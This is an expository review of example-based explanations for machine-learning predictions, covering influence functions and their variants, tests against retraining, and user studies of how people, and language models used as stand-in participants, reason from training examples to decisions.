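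Computing H⁻¹ directly is impractical for a large network, because the Hessian of a network with 25 million parameters would have more than 600 trillion entries. Koh and Liang instead approximate the product of H⁻¹ and the new case's gradient, then combine that product with the gradient of each training example. Even so, when Yeh and colleagues timed the two methods on small photographs, computing influence took an average of 267 seconds per test image, while computing representer values took 0.1 seconds after a single preparation of 7 seconds. For over 30% of the test images, the computed influence of every training example was exactly zero. Yeh and colleagues attribute such values to regions where the loss is flat, which a network can reach when it is very confident.

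The derivation also assumes that training has reached the lowest possible loss and that only one set of parameters achieves it. Neither is generally true of neural networks.

### When the nearest case has no influence

Similarity and influence can rank the same training data in opposite orders. Suppose a model trained on four houses predicts a house's price by multiplying its floor area by a single parameter. The best fit is 2,000 euros per square metre. The last two columns show how removing each training house would change the prediction for a new house of 100 m², first as estimated by the influence formula and then after refitting. Prices are in thousands of euros.

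| House | Floor area | Actual price | Model's price | Estimated change | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 m² | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 150 m² | 260 | 300 | +3.7 | +4.3 |
| C | 200 m² | 340 | 400 | +7.4 | +9.8 |
| D | 300 m² | 660 | 600 | −11.1 | −24.8 |

The model predicts 200,000 euros for the new house. House A is the same size and sold for exactly that price, yet removing it changes nothing, because the other three houses give the same parameter. House D is the least similar and has the most influence. To estimate its influence, we use the gradient of the predicted price, which is 100, in place of the gradient of the loss. House D's loss, taken as half its squared error, has a gradient of −60 × 300 = −18,000. The Hessian is the average squared floor area, 40,625. Multiplying 100 by −18,000 and dividing by 40,625 and by the four houses gives −11.1.

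House A is more useful to a buyer who wants to know whether 200,000 euros is reasonable, and house D to a developer who wants to know why the model adds 2,000 euros per square metre. The estimates have the right signs and order, but the one for D is less than half the true change, because deleting a quarter of the data is much more than a slight change in weight. The error would usually be much smaller with thousands of houses.

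Koh and Liang found, in real image data, that some of the training images that most helped a network recognise a fish were photographs of dogs that looked nothing like the fish. This makes sense for a network that learns to separate dogs from fish, since a dog can help set the boundary between them. But a user shown a dog as support for "fish" would probably assume that something had gone wrong.

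### Examples that oppose the prediction

Houses B and C pull the predicted price down, and D pulls it up. In a classifier, an opposing example pushes the network away from the class it predicted, so its weight is negative. The distance to a nearest neighbour in an embedding has no such sign, so it doesn't show whether the neighbour pushed the network in either direction. This is true even of a neighbour with a different label, which may look like counter-evidence.

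Most opposing examples have a different label from the prediction, though some have the same one. When Koh and Liang trained a simple model to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, training on one image of a 7 made the model worse at recognising another 7, because the model represented the two images very differently.

Opposing examples can reveal a fault that supporting examples would not. Yeh and colleagues examined a network that had misclassified 15 of 181 test photographs of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the same four training photographs were among those that most strongly opposed the label "antelope". Each showed antelopes with another animal, such as an elephant or a zebra, and was labeled only as the other animal. The network had apparently learned to give "antelope" a lower score when small antelopes appeared beside something larger, which photographs of deer would not have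 shown.

The designer also has to decide which label to examine. If the program predicts "malignant" and the mole is benign, the examples that most support the prediction are the ones that most oppose the true label. For two classes and the usual loss, *AIDE* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) proves that switching the label reverses the sign of every influence and multiplies them all by the same factor, so the examples are ranked in the opposite order.

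### Outliers that keep coming back

House D would top the list for every new house, because the model has only one parameter and D moves it the most. Larger networks have a milder form of the same problem. Influence depends on the gradient of the training example's loss, which tends to be large when the network fits the example badly. An unusual or mislabelled photograph therefore shifts the parameters a lot and affects many predictions.

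Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, measured how often this happens. They took 10,000 test photographs of ten kinds of object and found the five most supportive training examples for each. The lists contained 4,869 different photographs out of a possible 50,000, and the network gave these photographs' own labels an average probability of only 0.51.

RelatIF divides an example's influence on the new case by a measure of its effect on the whole model. One version divides by the length of H⁻¹∇L(z), which is how far the parameters would move. Another divides by the square root of the example's influence on its own loss, which limits the overall change in the model's outputs. Suppose an outlier moves the parameters by 10 units and changes this prediction by 2, while a typical melanoma moves them by 1 and changes the prediction by 0.9. Plain influence ranks the outlier first, but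 the first version of RelatIF ranks the melanoma first, with a score of 0.9 against 0.2.

With the first version, the lists for the same 10,000 photographs contained 26,381 different examples, and their average probability rose to 0.91. The change is easy to see in a network that predicts the language of a surname. For "Vasyukov", which the network correctly classified as Russian, plain influence returned Russian names that it had misclassified as Japanese, such as Tokovoi and Bakai. RelatIF returned names with the same ending as Vasyukov, such as Gasyukov and Tsarakov.

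These examples are more typical, but they should still affect the prediction. Barshan and colleagues checked this by removing the top example for each of 100 handwritten digits and retraining a simple model. The loss on the digit rose by 0.0106 on average for plain influence, 0.0084 for RelatIF and 0.0048 for the nearest neighbour. The standard errors were around 0.0025, so the test can't show whether plain influence or RelatIF picked the more influential examples. Removing RelatIF's choices moved the parameters about a tenth as far as removing those of plain influence. The test suggests that RelatIF loses little influence on the prediction by avoiding outliers.

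A RelatIF score no longer estimates the effect of removing the example, so it would be inaccurate for a designer to describe it that way to users. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) show in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* that, for a model with a single output, the score's size doesn't depend on the training example's label. This helps explain why mislabelled cases drop down the list, but it makes the score less useful to developers looking for them. Nematov and colleagues object that outliers can be informative when the new case is itself unusual. If the patient has a rare kind of mole, the one odd photograph that resembles it may be the best one to show the doctor.

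### Repetition and variety

Even a list without outliers can be repetitive. Nematov and colleagues describe a classifier that correctly marked a text message about a secret admirer as spam. The four most influential training examples were almost the same message with different telephone numbers, so a user who had read the first learned almost nothing from the other three.

The repetition comes from scoring each example separately and taking the highest scores. Tailor and colleagues note that this ignores how examples interact and so counts near-duplicates too heavily. They instead score a whole set by how much more uncertain the prediction would become without it. Once a set includes one secret-admirer message, adding a copy raises the score little, so the next example chosen is likely to be different. However, their score doesn't distinguish examples that support the prediction from those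 that oppose it, and a user judging the prediction would want to know which are which.

AIDE keeps the signs and adds variety. It first discards every training example whose influence is not extreme compared with the rest. It then sorts the others by their label and by the direction in which they push, which for a prediction of "malignant" gives four groups:

| | Pushes towards "malignant" | Pushes towards "benign" |
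|---|---|---|
| Labelled malignant | Support: melanomas like this mole | Oppose by contrast: melanomas that make this mole look less like one |
| Labelled benign | Support by contrast: benign moles that make this one look less benign | Oppose: benign moles like this one |

Within each group, AIDE builds a short list by repeatedly adding the example that most improves a weighted total of influence, closeness to the new case in the embedding, and difference from the examples already on the list. For the spam message, it chose one near-copy and a different dating advertisement as support, and two harmless messages as support by contrast. One of the harmless messages began "i have a date on sunday", so a reader could see that the classifier doesn't treat every mention of a date as spam.

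Nematov and colleagues report final settings of 0.8 for closeness and 0.2 for influence, although they also describe giving influence more importance for images. With settings like these, closeness mostly determines which of the influential examples a user sees. That seems sensible for readability, but the order of the list no longer reflects how much each example influenced the network.

If the user considers a prediction correct, AIDE shows only the supporting examples, both direct and by contrast. If she considers it wrong, AIDE shows all four groups. For an ambiguous prediction, it shows the direct supporters and opposers. This is awkward when the user is trying to find out whether the prediction is correct, because a doctor who wrongly accepts "malignant" would see only evidence for it. It would be safer to always show both supporters and opposers.

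### Comparing the estimates with retraining

Influence is meant to estimate the effect of removing a training example, so one way to test it is to remove some examples and retrain. Koh and Liang did this for a simple linear model of handwritten digits and found that the estimates closely matched the actual effects. They also tested a small neural network with 2,616 parameters, using the 100 training images with the most influence on one misclassified digit. The correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss was 0.86.

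The match was often much worse for larger networks. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, measured rank correlation over each test image's 40 most influential training images. Rank correlation is 1 when the estimates put the examples in the right order and about 0 when the order is no better than chance. For the handwritten digit that each network got most wrong, the correlation was 0.87 with a small network and 0.22 with ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image classifier. For ResNet-50 on small colour photographs, it was 0.36 for the worst test image and 0.09 for one with an average loss. The correlation was also lower for wider networks and networks trained without weight decay in several of the experiments, though on the colour photographs some networks did better without weight decay.

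Each figure comes from a single test image, and retraining itself causes part of the disagreement. Basu and colleagues also tried ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million photographs, and found correlations below 0.15 for two test images. But when they trained the network for two more rounds without removing any photographs, the loss on one of those images fell by 0.679. Removing one photograph in a million is unlikely to have an effect that can be distinguished from changes that large.

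In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) revisited these experiments and examined the procedures used to check influence estimates. According to Nematov and colleagues, Epifano's team concluded that influence functions are less fragile than Basu and colleagues had suggested.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argue that the earlier tests compared influence with the wrong thing. They trace the gap between influence and retraining to five sources:

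- Retraining from scratch can reach quite different parameters, whereas influence describes a small move from the present ones.
- Practical calculations add a term to H so that it has an inverse, and this term holds the parameters near their present values.
- Designers usually stop training early, so retraining also improves the network's fit to all the other examples.
- The formula treats a curved relationship as a straight line.
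- Programs only approximate the product with H⁻¹.

Across tasks that included image classification and language modelling, the first three sources accounted for most of the gap. They arise because the formula describes a small adjustment to the finished network, not because of calculation errors.

Bae and colleagues therefore defined another target. Starting from the trained network, they adjust the parameters to raise the loss on the removed example, while penalising changes to the network's other predictions and to the parameters. They call the result the proximal Bregman response function. The table gives the rank correlation between influence and each of the three possible targets for networks trained on handwritten digits. Each correlation was measured by removing 20 random examples, one at a time.

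| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the finished network | Adjusting the finished network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The figures for retraining are lower than many that Basu and colleagues reported, perhaps because a random example usually has little effect to detect. Basu and colleagues saw the same pattern in a small network, where the estimates were good for the most influential examples and poor for ordinary ones. Poor estimates for ordinary examples matter less for an explanation, since users see only the examples ranked most influential.

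Bae and colleagues' reply justifies the calculation but changes what a designer can claim. She could tell the doctor that adjusting the program to forget a certain photograph would make it less confident in "malignant", but not that the program would have answered "benign" if the clinic had never collected the photograph. Bae and colleagues point out that many uses, such as finding mislabelled examples, don't need this stronger claim. Explaining where a prediction came from does seem to need it.

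### Checking whether the examples make sense

*Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) proposed three minimum requirements for a similarity measure that can be checked without retraining. First, replacing the trained network with an untrained one should change the ranking of the training examples a good deal. If it doesn't, the measure ignores what the network learned. Second, the top example should have the label that the network predicted. Third, the top example should belong to the same subclass as the input, so that a cat classified as "animal" comes with another cat and not with a frog. The table gives average scores on the last two tests, where 1 means that the top example always met the requirement.

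| Measure | Depends on training | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between raw inputs | no | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Distance in the last embedding | yes | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Influence | yes | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| RelatIF | yes | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Cosine similarity of gradients | yes | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The best measure compares only the directions of the two gradients, not their lengths, and doesn't use the Hessian. Hanawa and colleagues recommend it for explanations that show similar cases. Its near-perfect score on the class test is less impressive than it looks, because an example's gradient depends on its label, so examples with different labels tend to have gradients that point in different directions.

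Both tests of the top example measure whether an explanation would look sensible, not whether it is true. If a picture of a dog really did help the network recognise a fish, the tests penalise influence for reporting it. Hanawa and colleagues defend the requirement because a nonsensical example may make people distrust a correct model. That is possible, but the requirement has the same drawback as Su and colleagues' suggestion of matching the majority label to the prediction.

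### The state of the art in 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly tests the weights of many examples at once. The standard measure is the linear datamodeling score, which *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) describes as a check on the assumption that the effects of examples add up. Researchers draw random subsets of the training data, retrain the network on each, and record the output for the new case. They also add up the estimated weights of the examples in each subset. The score is the rank correlation between these totals and the recorded outputs, averaged over many new cases. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) applies the test to GPT-2, a small language model, with 100 subsets each containing half of the training text.

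Removing half of the data has a much larger effect than removing one example, so random variation in training matters less. But two networks trained on the same subset still give different outputs, which lowers the score even if the weights are right. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) derives a correction for this noise. A high score shows only that the weights are right in total over thousands of examples, so the three examples a user sees at the top of the list could still be wrong.

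*Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that methods that learn the weights from retrained networks usually require tens of thousands of training runs. It describes TRAK, an alternative that needs far less computation, as accurate and practical for large models. TRAK compresses the gradients with random projections.

Averaging over many networks is another problem for explanations, because the doctor is using one particular network. A photograph may strongly affect that network and hardly affect others trained on the same data. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) uses a method called MAGIC, which computes the influence function exactly for a single training run by tracing each example's effect through every training step. The paper checks the resulting scores by retraining from a saved point with the data in the same order, so the checks measure what the scores predict. Even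 with an exact calculation, how well the scores predicted the results of retraining depended on the training recipe. A designer would therefore have to check her own network, since good results on another network don't guarantee good results on hers.

It is also unclear how much gradients add beyond simple similarity. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reviews conflicting results, including earlier work on text classification in which simple similarity did as well as influence functions. Word matching beat gradient-based methods in some tests of finding the training documents that state a known fact, and lost to them in others. Such tests count a document as correct if it states the fact, whether or not it affected the model. A document can state a fact and have almost no influence if hundreds of others state it too.

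## How people reason from examples to a judgement

Users still have to get from two or three training examples to a decision about a new case, however well a designer chooses the examples. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) studied how people do this by asking participants to think aloud as they decided whether to accept a model's predictions. Each participant saw training examples with some predictions and feature attribution with others.

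### The think-aloud study

Chen and colleagues picked 26 participants from 237 volunteers. They aimed for a mix of backgrounds, but 73% of the participants called themselves experts in machine learning or frequent users of its tools.

Half of the participants read census profiles, each giving a person's age, education, occupation, weekly working hours and five other facts, and judged whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. The other half read online biographies and judged whether each person was a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor. For each task, the researchers trained a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees. The forests were right on 80.8% of new profiles and 75.4% of new biographies.

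Each participant practised on five cases with feedback and then decided 16 cases alone. Afterwards they saw the same 16 cases in a different order, with the model's predictions. Eight cases came with feature attribution, shown as a bar chart for the profiles and as coloured words for the biographies. The other eight came with the two nearest neighbours from the training data, each shown with its true label and the model's prediction for it, so participants could see whether the model had got that neighbour right.

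The model was right on 10 of the 16 cases (62.5%) because the researchers included extra errors to see how people handled them. The table shows how often participants decided correctly, and how often they would have been correct by following the model or copying the neighbours' labels.

| Task | No AI | Feature attribution | Examples | Following the model | Copying the neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
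| Incomes | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% | 62.5% | 63% |
| Professions | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% | 62.5% | 60% |

With examples, people did better than they had alone and better than the model, a result called complementary performance. They also did better than someone who copied the neighbours' labels, so they must have added some judgement of their own.

The advantage of examples over feature attribution came entirely from cases the model got wrong. When the model was right, participants decided correctly in 114 of 130 cases with either explanation (totals for the two tasks, added up from Chen and colleagues' counts). When the model was wrong, they decided correctly in 34 of 78 cases with examples and 16 of 78 with feature attribution. Without any help, they had earlier got 38 and 31 of those same cases right, respectively. Examples mostly prevented the decline in catching errors that occurred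 with feature attribution, but they didn't make people better at it than they had been alone.

### Reasons for overriding the model

Chen and colleagues found three ways participants came to reject a prediction. These ways may overlap in a single decision, and any of them can lead someone to reject a correct prediction.

A strong view of the outcome could lead people to ignore the model's answer. One participant did so after seeing a truck driver's profile, knowing that some drivers who haul private goods earn good money. People with a weak view usually studied the explanation more closely, and tended to go along with the model if they found nothing wrong with it. With feature attribution, this led to mistakes. In the income task, participants switched from a correct answer to the model's wrong one eight times, and in five of those cases they had said they didn't have much of a view.

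The layout may have contributed. The coloured words were in the biography itself, and one participant complained that the colouring made them "think less". The neighbours were shown separately from the case, so people could read the case and form an opinion before looking at the neighbours, or skip them.

People also overrode the model because of their judgements about features. With feature attribution, they asked whether the model weighted each feature sensibly, whereas with examples they asked whether the neighbour was really like the new case and how much their differences mattered. One participant discounted a neighbour that seemed similar because they thought the difference between an associate's degree and a bachelor's degree could matter a good deal at a particular age.

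People sometimes learned from the examples which features to look for. One participant noticed that a biography mentioned the same sort of "sophisticated" art venues as its two neighbours, both professors, and correctly chose "professor" although the model had predicted "teacher". Another learned from a neighbour that an organisation named in the biography they were judging was involved in teaching, and changed their answer from psychologist to teacher. This happened more with biographies than with census profiles, presumably because a biography contains many more details that a reader might not understand.

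The last way participants reached a judgement was by noticing signs that the model was unreliable. With examples, most participants noticed when the model had misclassified the neighbours. Some also became suspicious when it gave different predictions for people of different genders. With feature attribution, the sign was much subtler, a near balance between the features pushing each way. Few participants remarked on it, and it was not strongly related to whether they decided correctly.

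### The model's errors on neighbours as a warning

The next table groups the decisions made with examples by how the model did on the two neighbours. It combines both tasks and gives the number of correct final decisions.

| Model's predictions on the neighbours | When the model was wrong on the new case | When the model was right on the new case |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 9 of 33 | 87 of 93 |
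| One right, one wrong | 5 of 22 | 27 of 37 |
| Both wrong | 20 of 23 | never happened |

When participants saw the model fail on both neighbours, its prediction was always wrong, and they nearly always rejected it. In eight of the 23 cases, the participant's own earlier answer had also been wrong, and in seven of those eight they rejected both answers.

Most of the model's errors came without this warning, however. In those 55 cases, participants were correct 14 times (25%), close to the 21% they managed with feature attribution. Most of the benefit of examples in this study therefore came from the errors with the warning, which were fewer than a third of the total.

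When one neighbour in a pair was misclassified and the other was not, the model was about as likely to be wrong as usual. It was wrong on 22 of the 59 cases with such a mixed pair, or 37%, compared with 37.5% of all the cases in the study. Seeing a mixed pair therefore gave participants no reason to become more doubtful about the new case.

This may be why examples did worse than feature attribution when the model was right and the participant had initially been wrong. With examples, participants switched to the correct answer in 66.7% of these cases for incomes and 58.3% for professions, compared with 70.6% and 72.2% with feature attribution. In the income task, all six people who saw a mixed pair here kept their wrong answer, while all twelve who saw the model get both neighbours right changed their minds. These are small samples, with 42 decisions for examples and 35 for feature attribution,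 but the pattern makes sense because someone who already disagrees with the model will probably focus on any mistake it has made.

It's less clear whether people were responding to the model's errors themselves. Suppose the model predicts "below $50,000" for the new person and for both neighbours, but both neighbours earned more. A participant could notice that the model was wrong twice and stop trusting it. They could also ignore the model's predictions and conclude that the new person probably earns more than $50,000 because two similar people did. Both lines of reasoning lead to the same correct answer. The think-aloud recordings give some support to the first, because most participants who had originally been right were eager to discredit the model once they saw it had failed twice. One participant, though, said they trusted the neighbours' true labels more than the model's predictions.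 Separating the two explanations would require showing one group the neighbours' labels without the model's predictions for them.

Recognising the model's errors takes no knowledge of the subject, so Chen and colleagues expected this skill to help the people who knew least. The five participants with the lowest scores averaged 43.8% alone, 52.5% with feature attribution and 70.0% with examples. People picked for a low score will usually do better the next time anyway, but that should apply equally to both explanations. However, the difference between the two explanations is only seven decisions out of 40.

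Participants often didn't know which type of explanation had helped them. Eleven preferred feature attribution, ten preferred examples and five had no preference. Seven of the eleven who preferred feature attribution had done better with examples.

A designer can easily remove the warning by accident. Chen and colleagues point to an earlier experiment by Wang and Yin, which found no advantage for examples over feature attribution. Wang and Yin showed only examples that the model classified correctly, so their participants could never see the model fail. Su and colleagues suggest choosing neighbours whose majority label matches the prediction, which would have a similar effect.

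The warning also works only if the model makes mistakes on its own training data. Large neural networks often fit nearly all of their training labels, so a user would almost always see the network get both neighbours right, whether or not it was right about the new case. The designer could instead take the neighbours from labelled cases kept out of training. These might still show where the network is weak, but they couldn't have influenced its prediction.

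### How far the results carry

Chen and colleagues describe their statistics as exploratory and ask readers to look at the trends instead of the p-values. Only 13 people did each task. The improvement with examples over no AI was statistically significant for professions (p = 0.04) but not quite for incomes (p = 0.07). Participants thought aloud, which probably made them more attentive than they would be at work.

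The study had no condition that showed people the model's prediction without an explanation. The "no AI" figures come from decisions participants made before seeing any prediction, so the rise to 71% combines the effect of seeing a prediction with the effect of seeing examples. The comparison with feature attribution is fairer because both kinds of explanation came with a prediction, but it doesn't show whether examples are better than a prediction alone.

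The complementary performance in the experiment also seems to have depended on the high share of errors among the model's predictions. Suppose participants had kept the same success rates on the model's right and wrong predictions, but the model had been right as often as it is on new data. With examples, they would have decided about 81% of the profiles and 76% of the biographies correctly, almost exactly the model's own accuracy. With feature attribution, they would have decided about 73% correctly in both tasks, so they would have done better to accept every prediction. People might also check less carefully when errors are rare.

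We can learn little from the study about examples that produced a prediction. The researchers chose neighbours by distance in the input features, treating a profile as a row of numbers and a biography as word counts. They would have shown the same two neighbours for any other model trained on the same data, and only the predictions printed beside them would have differed. There is no evidence that these neighbours had much influence on the forest. Participants used them as evidence about incomes and professions and to test the model on similar cases, and neighbours can serve both purposes without having influenced the model.

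Users may not keep this distinction in mind. *EUCA* (2021), a set of interviews and design guidelines for explanations aimed at ordinary users, reports that participants understood similar examples immediately. It also reports that they made up a decision process for the model by comparing the cases, although the examples revealed little about how the model decided. A user who does this with neighbours found by distance in the input features may become confident in a mistaken account of the model.

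An earlier study of heart recordings, *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021), tested experts and showed them neighbours that did produce the prediction. Eleven physicians and three medical students classified single heartbeats as normal or as one of three kinds of irregular beat. The system took each heartbeat's embedding from a neural network, found the 50 nearest training heartbeats, and predicted their most common label. Participants could see how the labels were distributed and overlay the neighbours' traces. For comparison, they also used a version that showed the network's own prediction, its probability and a feature attribution.

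When participants saw neighbours, they agreed with 48% of the wrong predictions and 70% of the correct ones. When they saw feature attribution, they agreed with 73% of the wrong predictions and 64% of the correct ones. Often they wanted more information about the patient before deciding, rather than rejecting a wrong prediction. That is sensible in a clinic, but it isn't the same as catching the error. The size of the gap between the two displays is uncertain, because each participant saw only four wrong predictions with each display and the displays differed in more than the explanation.

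The physicians reasoned much as Chen and colleagues' participants did. Ten of the fourteen picked out clinical patterns that the neighbours shared, such as a broad spike in the trace, and checked whether the new heartbeat had them too. When shown feature attributions, the physicians often abandoned their first reading and looked for something in the trace to justify the model's wrong answer.

Some physicians also disagreed with the neighbours' labels. The people who labelled the data had seen the heartbeats before and after the one they were labelling, which neither the model nor the physicians could see, so nearly identical traces sometimes had different labels. One participant thought that neighbours labelled as irregular were normal, and was unsure how to interpret the output. Examples can only support a judgement if the user believes their labels, and an expert has more reason to doubt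 them than a novice.

Examples may mislead people when they are shown without labels. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) left out both the neighbours' true labels and the model's predictions on them, so participants couldn't see when the model had got a neighbour wrong. Displays with examples made participants more likely to abandon a correct identification of a bird for the model's wrong one. The missing labels are only one possible reason for the different result, because these participants also didn't think aloud and were looking at photographs.

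### Language models as stand-in participants

In November 2026, *Beyond Proxy Metrics* reported a rerun of Chen and colleagues' design with 14 language models as participants, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each prompt contained an instruction to pretend to be a person with some technical knowledge of machine learning, five labelled practice cases, and a new case to decide. For each task, every language model answered 416 cases three times, once without advice, once with a prediction and feature attribution, and once with a prediction and two neighbours. As in the original, each neighbour was shown with its true label and the classifier's prediction for it. The original cases weren't available, so the researchers built new ones from the published description, using an older set of census records.

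For incomes, people had been most accurate with examples, then with no AI, then with feature attribution. The researchers scored each language model by the rank correlation between its order of the three conditions and the human order, so the accuracies themselves were not compared. All 14 models scored above zero, and for eight of them the 95% interval lay entirely above zero. Four matched the human order exactly, one came close with a tie, and nine scored 0.5.

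A score of 0.5 is hard to interpret because, with three conditions and no ties, it can result from swapping either pair of adjacent places. If feature attribution and no AI swapped places, examples still came first and the main result held. If examples and no AI swapped places, the language model did worse with examples than with no help, which contradicts the main result.

Half of the possible orders of three conditions score above zero, so a positive score from any one model is weak evidence. Fourteen positive scores are stronger evidence, but language models trained on similar text probably make similar mistakes, so they shouldn't count as 14 independent tests. The human order is also partly uncertain. In the income task, people scored 61.1% with no AI and 60.6% with feature attribution, a difference that could easily reverse if Chen and colleagues repeated the study with other people.

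The researchers learned less from the profession task because the language models already guessed professions from biographies so well that advice could hardly improve their answers. The researchers treated the income results as the main ones.

*Beyond Proxy Metrics* uses an analogy to explain why a ranking of conditions might carry over from language models to people even when the accuracies don't. Two badly calibrated thermometers can still agree on which of two rooms is warmer, as long as their errors differ by less than the rooms' temperatures do. Likewise, a language model may be far more accurate than a person in every condition and still rank the conditions correctly if its advantage is similar in each. As the analogy suggests, the language models agreed with people more often when the human averages were further apart, with a rank correlation of 0.54 across 26 comparisons from four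 studies.

A rerun like this can show that a display contains information a careful reader could use to decide better, but not that people would notice it. A language model is given a short text that includes the fact that both neighbours were misclassified, whereas a busy person may never look at that line. Repeated answers from one language model also don't reproduce the differences between people, such as those between Chen and colleagues' weakest participants and the rest. Language models can write out their reasoning, but *Beyond Proxy Metrics* cautions that this doesn't show that they reach their answers the way people do.

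The researchers recommend using language models to narrow down a list of explanations before testing the best ones on people, which seems about right. Language models would also make it easy to try conditions that the original study lacked. The researchers' rerun kept the "no AI" comparison, so it still can't separate the effect of the prediction from that of the examples. Adding a condition with the prediction alone would have required only a few hundred more answers per model.

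### Whether to show the weights

None of these displays gave people a number for how much each example counted. Chen and colleagues' participants saw two neighbours but not how near either one was. No study seems to have compared people's decisions with and without numerical weights on the same examples, so the evidence on whether the weights help is indirect.

In early versions of the heartbeat display, the designers showed the neighbours as dots along a line, placed according to their distance from the new heartbeat. The distances meant nothing to the intended users, and the dots bunched together so tightly that it was hard to select one. The designers settled on evenly spaced dots, which show only the order of similarity. *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* (2020) raises the same difficulty, that people find a degree of similarity or distance hard to interpret. For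 example, a physician who learns that a heartbeat lies at a distance of 3.1 can't tell whether that is near or far.

Ordering the examples, however, hides how far they are from the input, because fifty evenly spaced dots look the same whether the neighbours are all very close or all very distant. The physicians could partly make up for this by comparing the traces themselves, but this would be harder for someone looking at rows of census data.

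Precise numbers can also give people details to dispute. When Chen and colleagues' participants saw feature weights, they commented on sizes they found surprising, and one objected that the weight on occupation was "not high enough". In 95 cases with feature attribution, the model and the participant's first answer were both right, but in six of them the participant switched to a wrong answer, mostly because they disagreed with some detail of the explanation. With examples, this happened in none of 88 cases. These results suggest that a number can distract someone from a sound judgement, though people may react differently to weights on examples than to weights on features.

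The effect probably depends on what the number means. In a model that averages its training examples, a weight of 35% is that example's share of the vote. *Comparables XAI* describes a similar calculation for house prices. If two similar houses sold for $300,000 and $400,000 and have similarity weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the estimate is $320,000. A buyer who couldn't see the weights would probably guess $350,000. The paper's user studies compared ways of adjusting the prices for differences between the houses, but didn't test the effect of showing the weights. Influence scores can't be read as shares of a vote, and the scores of the few examples on the screen don't add up to the prediction. Even if an experiment found that people benefit from seeing vote shares, designers would have to test influence scores separately.

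## What users cannot see when the model's notion of similarity is hidden

When a doctor is shown a training scan beside a new one, she can see that the model treats the two as alike, but not which features it compared. Any two scans are alike in many ways, so she has to guess which similarities affected the prediction. If she guesses wrong, she may accept the prediction because of a similarity the model didn't use.

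### A scanner mark in two hospitals

In an invented example, a network has learned to recognise pneumonia from the chest X-rays of two hospitals. The first hospital uses a portable scanner for patients too ill to leave their beds, most of whom have pneumonia, and the scanner prints a small mark in the corner of each film. The second hospital's X-rays come from a clinic where few patients have pneumonia and the scanner prints no mark. The network's embedding of each film has two numbers. One is 3 if the film has the mark and 0 if it doesn't, and the other measures haze in the lungs from 0 to 1. The prediction is a weighted average of the training labels, so the training examples did produce it.

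The new film has the mark and a little haze, 0.2.

| Film | Mark | Haze | Label | Squared distance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.4 | pneumonia | 0.04 | 0.961 |
| B | yes | 0.5 | pneumonia | 0.09 | 0.914 |
| C | yes | 0.6 | pneumonia | 0.16 | 0.852 |
| D | no | 0.2 | healthy | 9.00 | 0.0001 |
| E | no | 0.3 | healthy | 9.01 | 0.0001 |

The program predicts pneumonia with a probability above 99.9% and shows films A, B and C. The doctor sees haze in all three and in the new film. She knows that haze can be a sign of pneumonia, so she concludes that the network detected it too, and she accepts the prediction.

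The haze made almost no difference. Without it, the new film would still be closest to A, B and C, and the probability would still be above 99.9%. If someone cropped out the mark, D and E would be closest and the probability would fall below 0.1%. Film D would have been the most useful for the doctor to see, since it has the same amount of haze as the new film and came from a healthy patient. The display leaves it out because it has no mark.

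The patient may still have pneumonia, but the doctor is mistaken to treat the program as a second opinion on the haze. Showing her the weights wouldn't correct this mistake, because they would accurately show that film A has 35% of the vote but not that it has that share because of the mark.

### Whether a plausible example is enough

Card and colleagues concede in *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers* that it is still difficult to explain why their model weighted the training examples as it did for a particular case. They argue that the weights are useful anyway, because a user can examine the basis of a prediction and judge whether the model is "doing something reasonable". On this view, the user needs only to see the labels and check that the examples are plausible matches.

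Inspecting the training examples works when a bad notion of similarity produces examples that look wrong. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) describes a nearest-neighbour classifier that labelled a photograph of an ibex, a wild goat, as a parachute. Both the ibex and the parachutes in the training images appeared against a blue sky with clouds. Anyone who saw those images would reject the prediction and could probably guess what had gone wrong.

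The check can also work for short texts, because a reader can see most of what two examples have in common. In one of Card and colleagues' examples, a programming question about how to "save data from editable division" had neighbours about passing data from a workspace and uploading data from Excel. The texts share little beyond the words "data from", so a reader has good reason to doubt that the neighbours reveal the question's topic.

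But the check fails when the examples look right to the user for reasons that differ from the model's. Films A, B and C pass easily because they show sick lungs, which is what she is looking for. The credibility score would not reveal the problem either, because the mark puts the new film very close to the pneumonia films.

Wrong examples are especially likely to look right when the classes look alike. Nguyen and colleagues asked people without special training whether a classifier's predictions were correct on images of 200 kinds of bird. People who saw the nearest training images rejected 33% of the wrong predictions, while those who saw an ordinary network's predictions without examples rejected 41%. The two groups judged different images, so the gap may not be due entirely to the examples, but the examples clearly weren't a reliable check.

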